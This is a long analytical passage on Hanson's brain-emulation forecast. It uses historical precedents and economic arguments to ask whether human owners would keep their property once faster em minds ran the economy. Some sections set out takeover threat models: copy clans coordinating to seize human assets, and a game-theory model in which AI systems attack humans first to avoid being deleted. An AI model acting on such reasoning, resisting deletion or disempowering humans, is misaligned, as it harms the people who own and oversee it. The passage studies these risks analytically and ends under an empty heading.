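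The pattern was similar elsewhere in Europe. In Belgium, according to research that Bengtsson and colleagues cite, landed property fell from 60% of national wealth in 1846 to 20% in 1913, yet nobles remained part of the economic elite. Most French noble families kept the bulk of their wealth through the revolution of 1789. Some who lost land to confiscation later lived on bonds they bought with the compensation.

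### Why so few landowners built factories

British landowners could see the factories going up and had more money than the people building them, but few joined in. *Noblemen and Gentlemen in Industry*, a chapter in Crouzet's (1985) study of the founders of British industry, finds landowners active in farming, canals, roads and mines but "very rarely in manufacturing". Many who owned forges or furnaces leased them to tenants. Another chapter, *Insiders and Outsiders*, reports that 42% of the industrialists in one sample already worked in industry when they set up on their own. Crouzet warns that his samples give only orders of magnitude.

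One explanation is that living on rent had taught landowners habits that suited them poorly to an industrial economy. In *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, Doepke and Zilibotti (2008) build a model in which parents pass on tastes that suit the life they expect their children to lead. Craftsmen taught their children patience and hard work because they earned little until they had learned their trade. Landowners received rent whether or not they worked, so they taught their children to enjoy leisure. This difference in tastes had little effect until industry began to reward thrift and effort.

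Their evidence fits this story, though it doesn't measure patience directly. Landowners bought few government bonds and few shares in the East India Company, and borrowed heavily to pay for their way of life. An observer in 1847 claimed that between half and two-thirds of English land was mortgaged. Younger sons also avoided business, even though they would inherit no estate and had to find an occupation. Almost no Cambridge graduates went into business before 1850, and only 5% did in the half-century after. Lack of skill doesn't seem to be the main reason, since 22% of the industrialists' fathers were farmers.

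A more patient landowner might still have found few factory shares to buy. Early factories were cheap to start, and their founders paid for expansion out of profits. Until 1825, British law also made it hard to set up a company with freely traded shares. This part of the comparison applies well to ems, because a clan that financed its own firms would not need human shareholders, just as those founders did not need landowners.

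Britain's landowners did well for a long time. Land remained a thoroughly worthwhile investment in the first phase of industrialisation, according to the historian Evans, and the greatest owners strengthened their position. Doepke and Zilibotti cite figures showing that rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, then fell by 27% by 1910. Landowners' debts did not fall with the rents. Many estates were entailed, so the law stopped the current owner from selling or splitting them. Entail protected a family from one reckless heir, but it kept the family from moving its money elsewhere. When the law loosened, indebted owners sold land on an enormous scale.

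The twentieth century was harder on rich owners of every kind. VoxEU's *Missing English Middle Class* describes a decline in the share of wealth held by the richest 1% in England, from 73% to 20%. Scott and Walker, in *The Comfortable, the Rich, and the Super-Rich*, trace most of the fall in British income inequality between 1911 and 1949 to a collapse in top incomes from capital, and note similar findings for France and the United States. Parliament contributed by raising the top rate of tax on estates from 8% in 1894 to 80% in 1949, without abolishing private property.

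British landowners had roughly a century to adjust between the first cotton mills and the fall in rents, while human owners in Hanson's forecast would have months. The human owners' advantage over the landowners is the index fund, which moves their money towards growing listed companies without requiring effort or a talent for business.

### Land reform, revolution and inflation

Irish landlords lost their estates gradually and by law, and they were paid for them. After a campaign of rent strikes, the Land Act of 1881 let courts set fair rents, and the first round of rulings cut rents by about a fifth on average. From 1885 the government lent tenants the full price of their farms, and the Act of 1903 gave landlords a 12% bonus for selling. About 3% of Irish farmers owned their land in 1870, and about 97% did by 1929, after the new Irish state had made the remaining sales compulsory. A landlord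 who sold in 1903 and invested the money sensibly could still live on the returns. Tenants outnumbered landlords and had most of the votes after 1884, but a rich government in London was willing to finance the sales.

Japanese landlords also received the compensation they were promised, but it turned out to be almost worthless. Under American occupation, a 1946 law required absentee owners to sell all their farmland to the state, and in most of the country it let resident landlords keep only about one hectare of rented land. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46% to 10%. The state paid prices fixed at 1945 levels, mostly in long-term bonds, while inflation was rapidly reducing the value of the currency.

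In November 1917, Russia's revolutionaries abolished landlords' property by decree, without payment. Early the next year they cancelled the tsarist state's debts, including bonds held by more than a million French savers. China's Communists redistributed more than 40% of the country's farmland between about 1950 and 1953, and estimates of the number of landlords killed range from several hundred thousand to a few million. Chinese factory owners fared better for a while, apparently because the state could use them as managers and had no similar use for landlords. The state took over their firms in 1956 but kept many of them on as managers and paid them 5% a year on an official valuation, until the Cultural Revolution ended the payments in 1966.

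The trade publication Investment Officer, reporting on a long-run study of markets, lists Russia in 1917, China in 1949 and Russia in 2022 as total losses for shareholders. In the 2022 case, which was very different, sanctions and Russian counter-measures after the invasion of Ukraine cut foreign investors off from their shares, but the companies kept operating and most Russian shareholders kept their holdings. Human owners could be in the same position as those foreign investors, holding claims on firms in em cities they couldn't enter, under courts over which they might have no influence.

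Inflation ruined owners who had lent their money, even though no one seized their property. In 1914 a dollar cost 4.2 German marks, and in November 1923 it cost 4.2 trillion. A widow who had put her savings into government bonds could no longer buy a loaf of bread with them. In 1925 lawmakers restored a quarter of the value of most mortgages but only 2.5% of the value of most government bonds. People who owned farms, houses or factories still had them, often free of the debts they had taken on to buy them. Inflation was much milder in France, but the franc had still lost four-fifths of its gold value by the time the government stabilised it in 1928, and pre-war bonds lost value with it. Human owners who lent money to ems at a fixed rate would run the same risk. Nearly every em might owe money for its own computer, and so would gain from inflation.

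### How long shares and bonds last

Most advice to invest for the long term rests on American data, but the United States was on the winning side in both world wars, and no revolution has closed its stock exchange. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann 1999) collects share prices for 39 countries from the 1920s onwards, including markets that war or political upheaval had interrupted. After inflation, American shares rose by 4.3% a year between 1921 and 1996, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over those 75 years, $1 would become about $23 in America and $1.80 in the typical other country. These figures leave out dividends, which many idle owners live on, so total returns were higher everywhere. Hanson sent an abstract of this work to a mailing list for futurists in February 1997, before the paper was published, under the heading "Some Econ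 Pessimism?".

Investors who spread their money around the world did much better than the median suggests. A summary of an earlier version, NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), compares several global indexes. One counts each market only since its last interruption and grew by 5.35% a year. Another includes markets that closed for good, assuming shareholders lost half their money, and grew by 4.74%. Over 74 years, the difference would leave an investor about a third poorer. But assuming a loss of only half is too optimistic for a revolution, and the data begin in 1921, after Russian shareholders had already lost everything.

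Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, assembled a combined total of about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including periods of war, hyperinflation and exchange closure. They classified countries as developed using only information available at the time, so that countries that later failed would stay in the sample. They then drew repeatedly from these returns to simulate possible outcomes for someone who bought a broad fund of one country's shares, reinvested the dividends and waited 30 years.

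| Result after 30 years, adjusted for inflation | All 39 countries |
|---|---|
| Chance of losing money | 12.1% |
| Value of $1 in the worst 1% of cases | $0.14 or less |
| Value of $1 in the worst 5% of cases | $0.47 or less |
| Value of $1 in the best 5% of cases | $23.30 or more |

With American data alone, the chance of a loss is only 1.2%. Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its shareholders lost 21% over the next 30 years, though the country had no war or revolution in that time.

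An industry can decline without ruining its owners. Railways made up 63% of the American stock market in 1900 and make up less than 1% today, but *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) finds that railway shares beat the market over that period. Railways shrank as a part of the market because new companies issued so many shares. This is an encouraging precedent for humans with old-fashioned assets, as long as ems still had some use for those assets, as people still had for railways.

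Owners who don't work also have to spend some of their returns. According to Dimson and colleagues, $1 invested in American shares in 1900 had grown to $3,296 after inflation by the end of 2025, if the owner reinvested everything. Someone who spent 4% of the portfolio every year would have ended with about $19. The American economy grew roughly fortyfold over the same period, so even this fortunate owner's share of the economy would have halved. Spending at the same rate from long-term government bonds would have reduced $1 to about four cents.

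An owner who needs to sell shares to buy food also depends on the exchange being open. Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets* lists closures from August 1944 to June 1948 in Germany and from September 1945 to May 1949 in Japan. Either closure would outlast Hanson's whole em era. The exchanges in Warsaw, Budapest and Bucharest stayed shut until after the fall of communism. *Negative Bubbles* (Goetzmann and Kim, 2017), a study of 101 markets since 1698, found that gains typically follow the very largest yearly falls. Those gains go to people who can wait, as a worker with a wage usually can.

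Spreading money across countries protected investors in the past because countries failed separately. A French saver could lose money on Russian bonds and still hold American railway shares. If ems everywhere came to the same decision about human property, investing in 39 countries would protect an owner no better than investing in one.

### Which owners were safe

The owners who fared best held productive property instead of fixed sums of money, owed little, and had some of their wealth abroad. Human owners could do the same by investing in a broad fund and having no mortgage. A strong political position would be harder to get. Swedish nobles had their own house of parliament until 1866 and were greatly overrepresented in politics afterwards. Even so, a land reform by a strong king with an empty treasury cut their share of arable land from 65% in 1658 to between 33% and 40% by the end of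 the century.

The worst losses came in countries just weakened by a ruinous war. Russia's army was collapsing in 1917, China had been through an invasion and a civil war, and Germany and Japan had lost world wars. Either power then passed to people with no obligations to the old owners, or the state could no longer pay its debts in sound money. If the same pattern held, an em economy that grew up peacefully under existing courts would be much safer for humans than one that came out of a war between countries racing to build it.

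These lessons come from a small and uneven set of cases. Historians write more about revolutions than about centuries in which landlords simply collected rent, which makes property look less secure than it was. Stock market data have the opposite bias, because successful markets keep better records. CFA Institute's *What Price Risk?* recounts that critics faulted the early work of Dimson, Marsh and Staunton for leaving out markets that failed, and that the three later broadened their data.

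It is also unclear how to convert human history into em time. Dimson and colleagues follow 35 markets over as many as 126 years, and three total losses in such a record amount to roughly one per thousand years of a market's history. If the danger depends on calendar time, a human who lives on investments for 30 years faces about a 3% risk of total loss. If it depends on the subjective time of the ems who run the courts and companies, each calendar year contains a thousand subjective years and carries a risk of about 63%. Some dangers, such as a human war, would probably depend on calendar time, while changes in em law and opinion would depend on subjective time.

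Copying removes another historical safeguard. The people who took property in the past were a mixed group who soon quarrelled over it, and they often needed some of the old owners' skills, as the Chinese state needed its factory managers. Members of a large em clan share the same memories and habits, so they would be less likely to quarrel, and ems would hardly need human managers. Humans who lost their assets would also be worse off than the Russian nobles who fled the revolution and could drive taxis in Paris, because in an em economy they could earn a living only from other humans who still had assets.

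## Whether emulations would seize human property by force

In the em era, ems would run the power stations, the banks and the records of who owns which shares. Humans would own much of the economy without operating any of it. Hanson has argued since 1994 that ems would probably still leave human property alone, and his argument doesn't depend on ems being kind.

Hanson asked what would happen if short people revolted tonight and killed all the tall people. Short people could do this, but they know that blond people might be killed next week and that nobody can say where the killing would stop. Many short people also have tall friends. Young people could likewise refuse to repay their student loans or to support the old. Most societies contain groups that could take over by force if their members could coordinate, but these groups very rarely try.

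### Who would be next?

Hanson argues in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that everyone outside a small group could always agree to break the law and rob the people inside it. Organising this takes effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. People who have organised one robbery can organise the next more easily, so each robber has reason to fear becoming a victim. Anyone who foresees this may oppose the first robbery even if they would gain from it.

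Integration also discourages seizure. Victims with friends and business partners everywhere hear about the plan early and can retaliate against whoever proposed it, propose a different target, or fight. Their ruin also hurts the people who do business with them or care about them.

A clan of engineers might propose cancelling every share a human owns. A clan of accountants would also gain from this, but its retired members live on shares and do no work. If humans could lose their shares for not working, so could those retirees. An em bank that had accepted human shares as security for loans would also lose money, so it would have good reason to warn its customers.

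A reader of Hanson's post doubted that such attacks are rare, given how many groups have tried to exterminate others in the past 200 years. Hanson had already accepted in 1994 that violence is common between nations, between separated ethnic groups, and between slaves and owners. He claims only that well-integrated groups are much safer. Germany's Jews are one terrible exception. They were prominent in business and the professions before 1933, and many had married non-Jews, but the Nazi state robbed them and then murdered those it could reach. Integration gives a government more to lose from an attack, but one that wants it badly enough may attack anyway.

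### Why Hanson puts law before values

Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they wanted in the future. According to his account on Overcoming Bias, most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. He thought this was like choosing a country to retire to because its people were sickly. A sensible retiree looks for low prices, good company and little risk of robbery, and doesn't need to share the locals' tastes or opinions. By the same reasoning, Hanson holds that humans who retire among much more capable minds should care mainly about whether those minds obey the law, provided they use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans.

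The condition matters because it gives ems a selfish reason to protect humans. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers's writing on machines far more intelligent than people, Hanson recommended strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could save for their later years and pay younger ones to keep up old loyalties. If ems relied on the same contracts, they would hesitate to break those held by humans, because doing so might start to undermine other contracts. Hanson considered this far easier than Chalmers's ideal of proving that machines, and whatever machines they build, will always have benign values. He agreed that it wouldn't work in every scenario.

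Values still affect what people do when they can break the law and get away with it. A commenter on Hanson's post about his students argued that fair markets appeared only where people stopped the powerful from cheating, so any law shared with robots must also keep power from becoming too concentrated. Hanson's argument works best if power is spread among many ems who need courts to protect them from each other. It gives humans little reason to feel safe from a single em or clan strong enough to ignore the courts.

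It also led him, in 1994, to advise humans against banishing uploads to "space, the seas, or the attic", taxing them especially heavily, or treating them as property. He said uploads should live and work among ordinary people and use the same institutions to borrow, lend and trade. Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* extends this advice to any strange and potentially powerful creatures. People should live among them, so that natural alliances include members of both groups, and should avoid laws that formally treat the groups differently.

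Hanson's own forecast makes this advice hard to follow, because humans in his book live far from the em cities. Conversation would also be difficult, since an em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a human's ten-second pause as nearly three hours. Some ems could run slowly enough to be good company for humans, but those ems wouldn't be managing the economy.

Financial ties would survive the distance better. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. It also cites research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today. Human owners may therefore benefit from encouraging ems to save. An em that only pays rent and interest to humans might welcome a seizure because it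 would end those payments, but an em with its own retirement fund would lose money if the seizure wrecked the stock market.

### A group that is easy to pick out

Ems could agree to take property from biological humans and stop there, with much less fear that the rule would later extend to them than people would have about a law against tall people. Such a law would worry many people of middling height, because nobody can say exactly where "tall" begins, but no em has a biological brain or expects to acquire one. Hanson advises making the boundary between "them" and "us" less noticeable, which implies that a noticeable boundary is dangerous, and few boundaries would be easier to notice than the one between ems and biological humans.

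After robbing humans, however, ems could single out other clearly defined groups. Each clan consists of copies of one person, so its members would be easy to identify. A clan that owned 5% of the economy and had few allies would be an obvious second target. Its members might therefore defend human property for the reason Hanson gives.

Ems would also benefit from a long-established custom of leaving earlier owners alone, because when a cheaper kind of mind replaces them, they will be the rich, idle owners whose property the newcomers could take. For a typical em, though, that replacement would be one or two thousand subjective years away. Clans that planned for their copies in the distant future might care about it, but an em hired for an afternoon's work probably wouldn't.

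### What ems would gain

Ems' temptation to seize human property would change as humans' share of wealth shrank. The table assumes that the economy doubles every month, with 10% leakage per doubling. It shows how much richer ems as a group would become by taking everything humans still owned, and how long an interruption to economic growth would cancel that gain.

| Time since the em era began | Human share | Em wealth after a seizure that costs nothing | Interruption that would cancel the gain |
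|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90% | 10 times as much | 101 days |
| 10 months | 35% | 1.5 times as much | 19 days |
| 24 months | 8% | 1.09 times as much | 4 days |

Ems would have most to gain from seizing human property in the first months, but humans would still control the police and armies then, and many ems would have known humans all their lives. By the time ems were strong enough to win easily, human property might be hardly worth taking. The risk of robbery would therefore fall as the human share of wealth shrank, provided it did shrink.

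The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because four calendar days are about eleven years to a typical em. A seizure after two years would benefit ems as a group unless their courts and markets took roughly a decade of subjective time to recover. Its organisers might also keep most of the proceeds, and a leader who could take a tenth of all human property would have a strong motive even if the average em gained almost nothing.

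### Clans that act as one

Hanson's argument assumes that robbers find it hard to organise, but copying could make this much easier. Shulman describes how a clan could test copies of a candidate in staged situations, examine its software, and learn what it was loyal to. The clan would save a copy that passed and make as many more from it as needed. Each would work briefly and then agree to be deleted and replaced by a fresh one, before experience could change its loyalties. A large group could stay united this way without outside law.

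Shulman calls such a group a superorganism. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman 2010), the abstract of a talk in Oxford, compares such groups with social insects. Members could accept deletion without holding an unusual view of death. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who rejects that view might still accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death, knowing that other copies will carry on their life's work.

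Competition could then make superorganisms common. A clan whose members don't mind deletion can start every task with a copy saved when it was freshest. Shulman thinks this might multiply the clan's productivity several times on short tasks. The clan can also try a training method on thousands of copies and keep only the best. When most ems earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, a clan with a modest advantage can outbid the rest for it.

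In Shulman's most alarming example, a country could destroy its rival by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own inhabitants. Inhabitants who cared about their own lives would probably refuse, since each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could regard the same losses as routine, since it could replace the dead as soon as new computers were ready. Friendships and fear of punishment would do little to restrain such an attacker.

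Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values has costs and has worked much better in small groups than in large ones. Teams share more than firms, and firms more than nations. Copies also diverge as they learn different jobs, and nobody may know how to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan that kept resetting its members to the same saved copy would avoid disagreements but lose much of this learning. Hanson conceded that ems trained together and then copied would coordinate "a bit better", but he saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

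He also pointed out that even a perfectly united clan needs protection from other clans, which might steal from it or enslave its members. Once ems have a property system for this purpose, they can easily use it within clans too. This is a good answer to the idea that ems would have no use for property law, but it doesn't show that their law must cover humans.

A conspiracy might not need a whole civilisation to agree. Hanson expects about a thousand clans to earn most of the wages, so their leaders could negotiate as a few hundred large firms might. Outsiders would find it harder to detect planning inside a single clan, because its members might have no human friends. Typical ems would have more than five subjective years to prepare over a single weekend. Hanson expects well-integrated victims to hear about such a plan early, but humans probably wouldn't.

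A small number of long-lived clans might also need courts less than Hanson supposes. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan asked why humans and AI systems couldn't rely on reputation instead of contracts. Salib answered that reputation works well in close communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, but that large economies of strangers also need law. A thousand clans that had traded for centuries of subjective time would be a close community. They could damage the courts by robbing humans and still trust each other enough to do business.

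Copying would also make some conspiracies harder. If the original person would never rob humans, a million fresh copies probably wouldn't either, and a conspirator couldn't hope to find a few corruptible ones among them. Shulman suggests that rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through joint inspection teams of copies from each side, which would regularly return to a saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. Such teams could enforce an agreement to protect human property or an agreement to divide it up.

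### A game between humans and AI systems

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, analyze the problem with game theory. They consider AI systems that match humans at most work, think strategically, and have somewhat different goals from their owners. In their model, humans and AI systems can each either attack, which means trying to disempower the other side for good, or leave the other side alone.

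| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | Each side gets 1,000 | AI systems get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AI systems leave humans alone | AI systems get 0, humans get 5,000 | Each side gets 3,000 |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by also holding back. Attacking is therefore better for the AI systems whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if they held back.

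Salib and Goldstein think present law puts the two sides in this position because an AI system is its owner's property. A company that owns a system sharing 40% of its goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%, and the law lets the company delete the old system whenever it likes. If the system resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company. The system can foresee this, so its best chance is to attack first and with great force. The threat of punishment won't deter it, since it already expects to lose everything.

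Forbidding companies to delete AI systems might not be enough. In one version, under such a ban, AI systems that obey get 1,500 and the humans who exploit them get 3,500, which both prefer to war. But if a successful surprise attack were worth only 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with 2,999 at most, and the peaceful arrangement would collapse because they could get 3,000 by not exploiting the systems at all. A right not to be deleted is also hard to believe in, because humans lose whatever the AI systems gain from it and will be tempted to take it back.

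A contract not to attack wouldn't help, since nobody could sue after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein instead propose making small contracts possible by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them. A system could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal if either side cheated. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking and ending the trade.

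They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. With their numbers, this is true only for very patient players. If each trade were worth 0.06% less than the one before, an endless series of trades would add up to no more than 5,000.

Even when trade is worth more than war, each side does better by attacking if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting AI systems the rights early, before they are dangerous. Humans would then be giving up profits they could easily have kept, which would make their peaceful intentions more believable.

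### How much of the game fits ems

The model's point about ownership applies well to ems. An em that its owner can delete, copy or torture at will has little to lose by rebelling. Savings and legal rights would give it much more to lose, and a court could fine it for small offences instead of being able to threaten only destruction. This supports Hanson's 1994 warning against treating ems as property. Ems would also share more of humans' goals than the AI systems in the model do, so humans and ems might value peace more from the start.

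The argument that trade keeps the peace applies poorly to the em era, when humans would mostly be landlords, lenders and shareholders. Ems who killed their human landlords would not lose business, as a shopkeeper does by killing a customer. They could stop paying rent and keep using the computers, which would work without their owners. Salib and Goldstein accept that trading existing resources keeps the peace only until the resources have changed hands, and that peace after that requires AI systems to still want human labour.

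They think this could last a long time because of comparative advantage. An AI system that is better than humans at everything might still hire them to maintain its computers if doing the job itself would use scarce chips that it needed for more valuable work. Humans wouldn't compete for those chips, but they do need energy, and an AI system that was short of energy would prefer to do the work itself and let the humans starve. Ems need both chips and energy. Another em would do almost any job for little more than the cost of its hardware and power, so human labour would give ems little reason to keep the peace.

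Ems' speed further weakens their incentive to trade rather than attack. An em that traded with a human once a day would wait almost three subjective years between trades. If it valued gains 1% less for each subjective year of waiting, an endless series of trades worth 3 each would be worth only about 110 to it, far less than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. The figure would be higher if the trades grew more valuable over time, or if ems were extremely patient. The peaceful result also depends on neither side knowing when the trading will end, and ems might well foresee the end of their era.

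Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, on the grounds that copies with identical goals may act as a single decision-maker. That description fits one of Shulman's superorganisms better than a thousand competing clans. Rivalry among clans would make an attack on humans harder to organise than it is in their model. However, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely, because a sudden rise in numbers could upset the balance, and an em economy depends on free copying.

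The model also leaves out AI systems strong enough to defeat humans with almost no loss to themselves. Salib told Filan that the AI systems must be strong enough to threaten humans but still vulnerable to them. Ems might pass through this middle range quickly if output grew 4,000-fold in the first year.

Another of Salib and Goldstein's examples shows what could happen near the upper end. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40%, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. If ems instead had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% and humans 4%. Ems who owned 92% would do better to keep the peace. If ems owned only 65%, humans would have to hand over another 11% of all resources to make peace as good for ems as war. Humans might do this by accepting higher taxes, and would then lose property to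 the threat of force without a revolt.

### Caplan's risk per generation

Caplan's objection that small risks would add up over many em generations rests on a short calculation. On Econlib, he put the chance that any one generation would rob humanity at 0.5%, and concluded that humans would face a risk of about 40% in each calendar year. If the risk is the same in every generation and each is independent of the last, the chance that a seizure happens within n generations is

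1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

This gives 39% for 100 generations. Caplan didn't state how many generations he assumed, but his 40% requires about 100 a year. If ems run at 1,000 times human speed, each generation would have to last ten subjective years. At that speed, 30-year generations would give about 33 a year and a risk of 15%. Caplan's figure fits 30-year generations if ems run at 3,000 times human speed, which is consistent with his remark that they live through millennia in a human year.

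| Risk per generation | One year, 33 generations | One year, 100 generations | Two years, 33 generations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 15% | 39% | 28% |
| 3% | 63% | 95% | 87% |

Caplan offered no evidence for the 0.5% figure. Stock markets have suffered about one total loss per thousand years of combined operation, which suggests a risk closer to 3% per 30-year generation. But most of those losses followed wars or revolutions, and none involved owners and workers with such different minds and bodies. The table mainly shows that a risk too small to measure in one generation could be very large for a human who lives through dozens of generations every year.

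The assumption of independence probably makes the total risk too high. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that em society is the sort that would rob humans, with a 5% risk in each generation, and a nine-in-ten chance that it never would. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5%. But the total after 33 generations is only 8%, and it can never exceed 10%, the chance that em society is the dangerous sort. Each peaceful generation would be evidence that it is the safer sort.

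This seems closer to the truth for ems than for biological people, whose children can grow up to reject their parents' beliefs. A clan can keep starting new workers from the same saved mind, so if that mind respected human property, each new copy begins with the same attitude. But a financial crash or a war between clans would tempt copies in ways the original never experienced, and such events would keep adding risk.

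The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. It might fall as the human share shrank and respect for human property became an old custom, or rise as the ems who had known humans retired and the rest became strong enough to win easily. If these changes roughly cancelled out over the first year, 15% would fairly illustrate what Caplan's starting number implies, but it isn't a forecast.

Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. In the exchange on Econlib, he answered that he had offered only a "reasonable hope" for the em era, with few guarantees. Caplan replied that guarantees weren't the issue. He said his argument implied that humans would probably be wiped out within a year, and he asked Hanson what was wrong with it. Caplan overstated his result, since 40% is less than an even chance and people can lose their property without dying. But his question was fair, and Hanson's answer didn't address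 it.

The short length of the em era gives humans only limited protection, because whatever replaced the ems would also have to respect human ownership. If the chance of seizure were a constant 15% a year, humans would have about a 72% chance of keeping their property for two years, but less than a 1% chance of keeping it for 30.

### Choosing docile minds

Caplan doesn't expect any of this to happen. He meant his calculation to show what would follow if ems were as human as Hanson supposes, but he thinks they wouldn't be. If employers can copy anyone they like, he argued on Econlib, they will choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who are content to serve. In his view, ems selected this way would pose no serious threat to humans even in the long run. He hopes the em era comes, though he considers it astronomically unlikely.

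Employers could select emulations unusually well because they could watch thousands of copies of a candidate under temptation before hiring one. Shulman's tests would make it even easier to screen for loyalty. But employers would also want ability, and Hanson replied to Caplan that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people in the world today. Some brilliant people are also humble and obedient, but nobody has tested whether there are enough of them to fill every important job.

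Obedience would protect human owners only if ems obeyed humans. Most ems would take their orders from other ems, because humans are too slow to supervise them. A million docile clerks would be unlikely to start a revolt, but they might delete every human's name from the share register if the em in charge of it told them to. Docile soldiers would be at least as dangerous under an ambitious commander. Caplan's protection would work only if the most powerful ems were docile too, and their jobs would reward ems who weren't.

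Caplan predicts that ems will be treated much as Hanson warned against. Hanson would put ems under the same laws as humans, so that they have a stake in preserving those laws. Caplan expects the creators of ems to pick docile minds, and thinks the creators could use threats and pain to make ems work. If owners treated ems this way and their tests failed to detect a few resentful clans, humans would have created the segregated, rightless class that Hanson considers most likely to rebel. The opposite mistake, giving legal rights to ems who would have served without rights, would cost human owners some of their profits.

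## How human owners could lose control without a revolt

Human owners could keep every share they hold and still have no say in what their companies do. Caplan doubts this, and on Econlib he objected to Hanson's description of humans as marginal in the em era. He wrote that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginal, even if none of them ever ran a company, because they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". In his next reply, he asked whether anyone should pity the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble cars.

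Hanson agreed that humans could own most of the em world "for a while" and direct how its spare resources were spent. But when an Econlib reader assumed that humans would control the ems they owned, Hanson answered that control isn't always easy, and pointed to how little control stockholders have over public firms today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar argument by Millidge, who thinks owning capital is not enough to keep power while technology changes quickly. In Millidge's view, the real power lies with managers, who know far more about a firm than its scattered investors do.

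### Shareholders a thousand times too slow

Economists call this the principal-agent problem. An owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent) who has different interests and knows things the owner doesn't. No contract can cover everything the manager might do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the difficulty of writing such a contract with that of telling an AI system exactly what its designers want. Shareholders cope by electing directors, reading audited accounts and tying managers' pay to the share price, all at human speed.

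Managers running at 1,000 times human speed would work for 250 subjective years between quarterly reports. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, expects an em's career to last a subjective century or two, so a chief executive who started the day after one report could have retired before the next. American companies generally have four business days to report a major event, which would be 11 subjective years for these managers. British public companies must give 21 days' notice of an annual meeting, or 57 subjective years. Em bosses would usually run faster than their subordinates, so the gap in speed between human owners and top executives would be even wider.

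In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information, hidden actions and noisy results. Emulations that run faster than their human owners have more time for hidden actions between inspections. But Hanson doubts that owners do worse just because their agents are more capable. He imagines a rich or royal twelve-year-old hiring people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and suspects that the child gains from hiring cleverer people.

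Stuart Armstrong disputes this in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. In 1483, Richard took the English throne from his twelve-year-old nephew, Edward V, whom he was supposed to protect. A child with a trust fund today is much safer because a judge can remove a dishonest trustee, whereas nobody in England could easily remove Richard. Human owners could likewise risk hiring very clever managers if independent courts supervised them at em speed.

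Em shareholders could do much of the work of monitoring managers. If they held the same kind of share as humans, they would have reason to catch a manager who steals, and humans with index funds would benefit without monitoring anyone themselves. In his chapter summaries, Hanson also predicts more support for hostile takeovers, in which outsiders buy a badly run firm and replace its managers. Copying would also make audits easier, because a firm could show its secrets to a short-lived copy of an auditor, which would report only whether the accounts were honest and then end.

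None of this helps much if managers and em shareholders act together against humans, for instance by selling cheap new shares only to ems. Ordinary fees could also hurt human owners. A fund manager who charged 1% of assets per subjective year would take 57% of the fund each calendar month, so human owners would get poorer even as the economy doubled. Em savers would refuse to pay this fee, since their wealth would grow by only about 0.8% per subjective year. Humans would need to check whether their contracts set fees per subjective year or per calendar year.

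### Who gets a vote

If a trillion ems ran at 1,000 times human speed alongside eight billion humans, the rule for counting votes would affect the outcome more than anyone's opinions would.

| Voting rule | Human share of the vote |
|---|---|
| One vote for each human and each copy | 0.8% |
| Votes in proportion to speed | 0.0008% |
| One vote for each human and each of 1,000 clans | over 99.999% |

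Hanson predicts in his summaries that one vote per em would work badly. The likely reason is that hardware costs rise in proportion to speed, so a clan could replace one em running at 1,000 times human speed with 1,000 human-speed copies at no extra cost and get 1,000 votes. Weighting votes by speed would prevent this, but officials would have to monitor ems intrusively to know their speeds. Slow em retirees would also lose most of their votes, and Hanson counts on them as allies for humans because wars and revolutions among ems would endanger both groups.

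In existing countries, human voters and legislators could refuse to let ems vote. But they could not stop ems from voting in a new em city, or in a small country that offered ems the vote to attract them. Human shareholders elsewhere would then be foreign investors, and their investments there would be subject to whatever business laws the ems chose.

### Taxes and inflation

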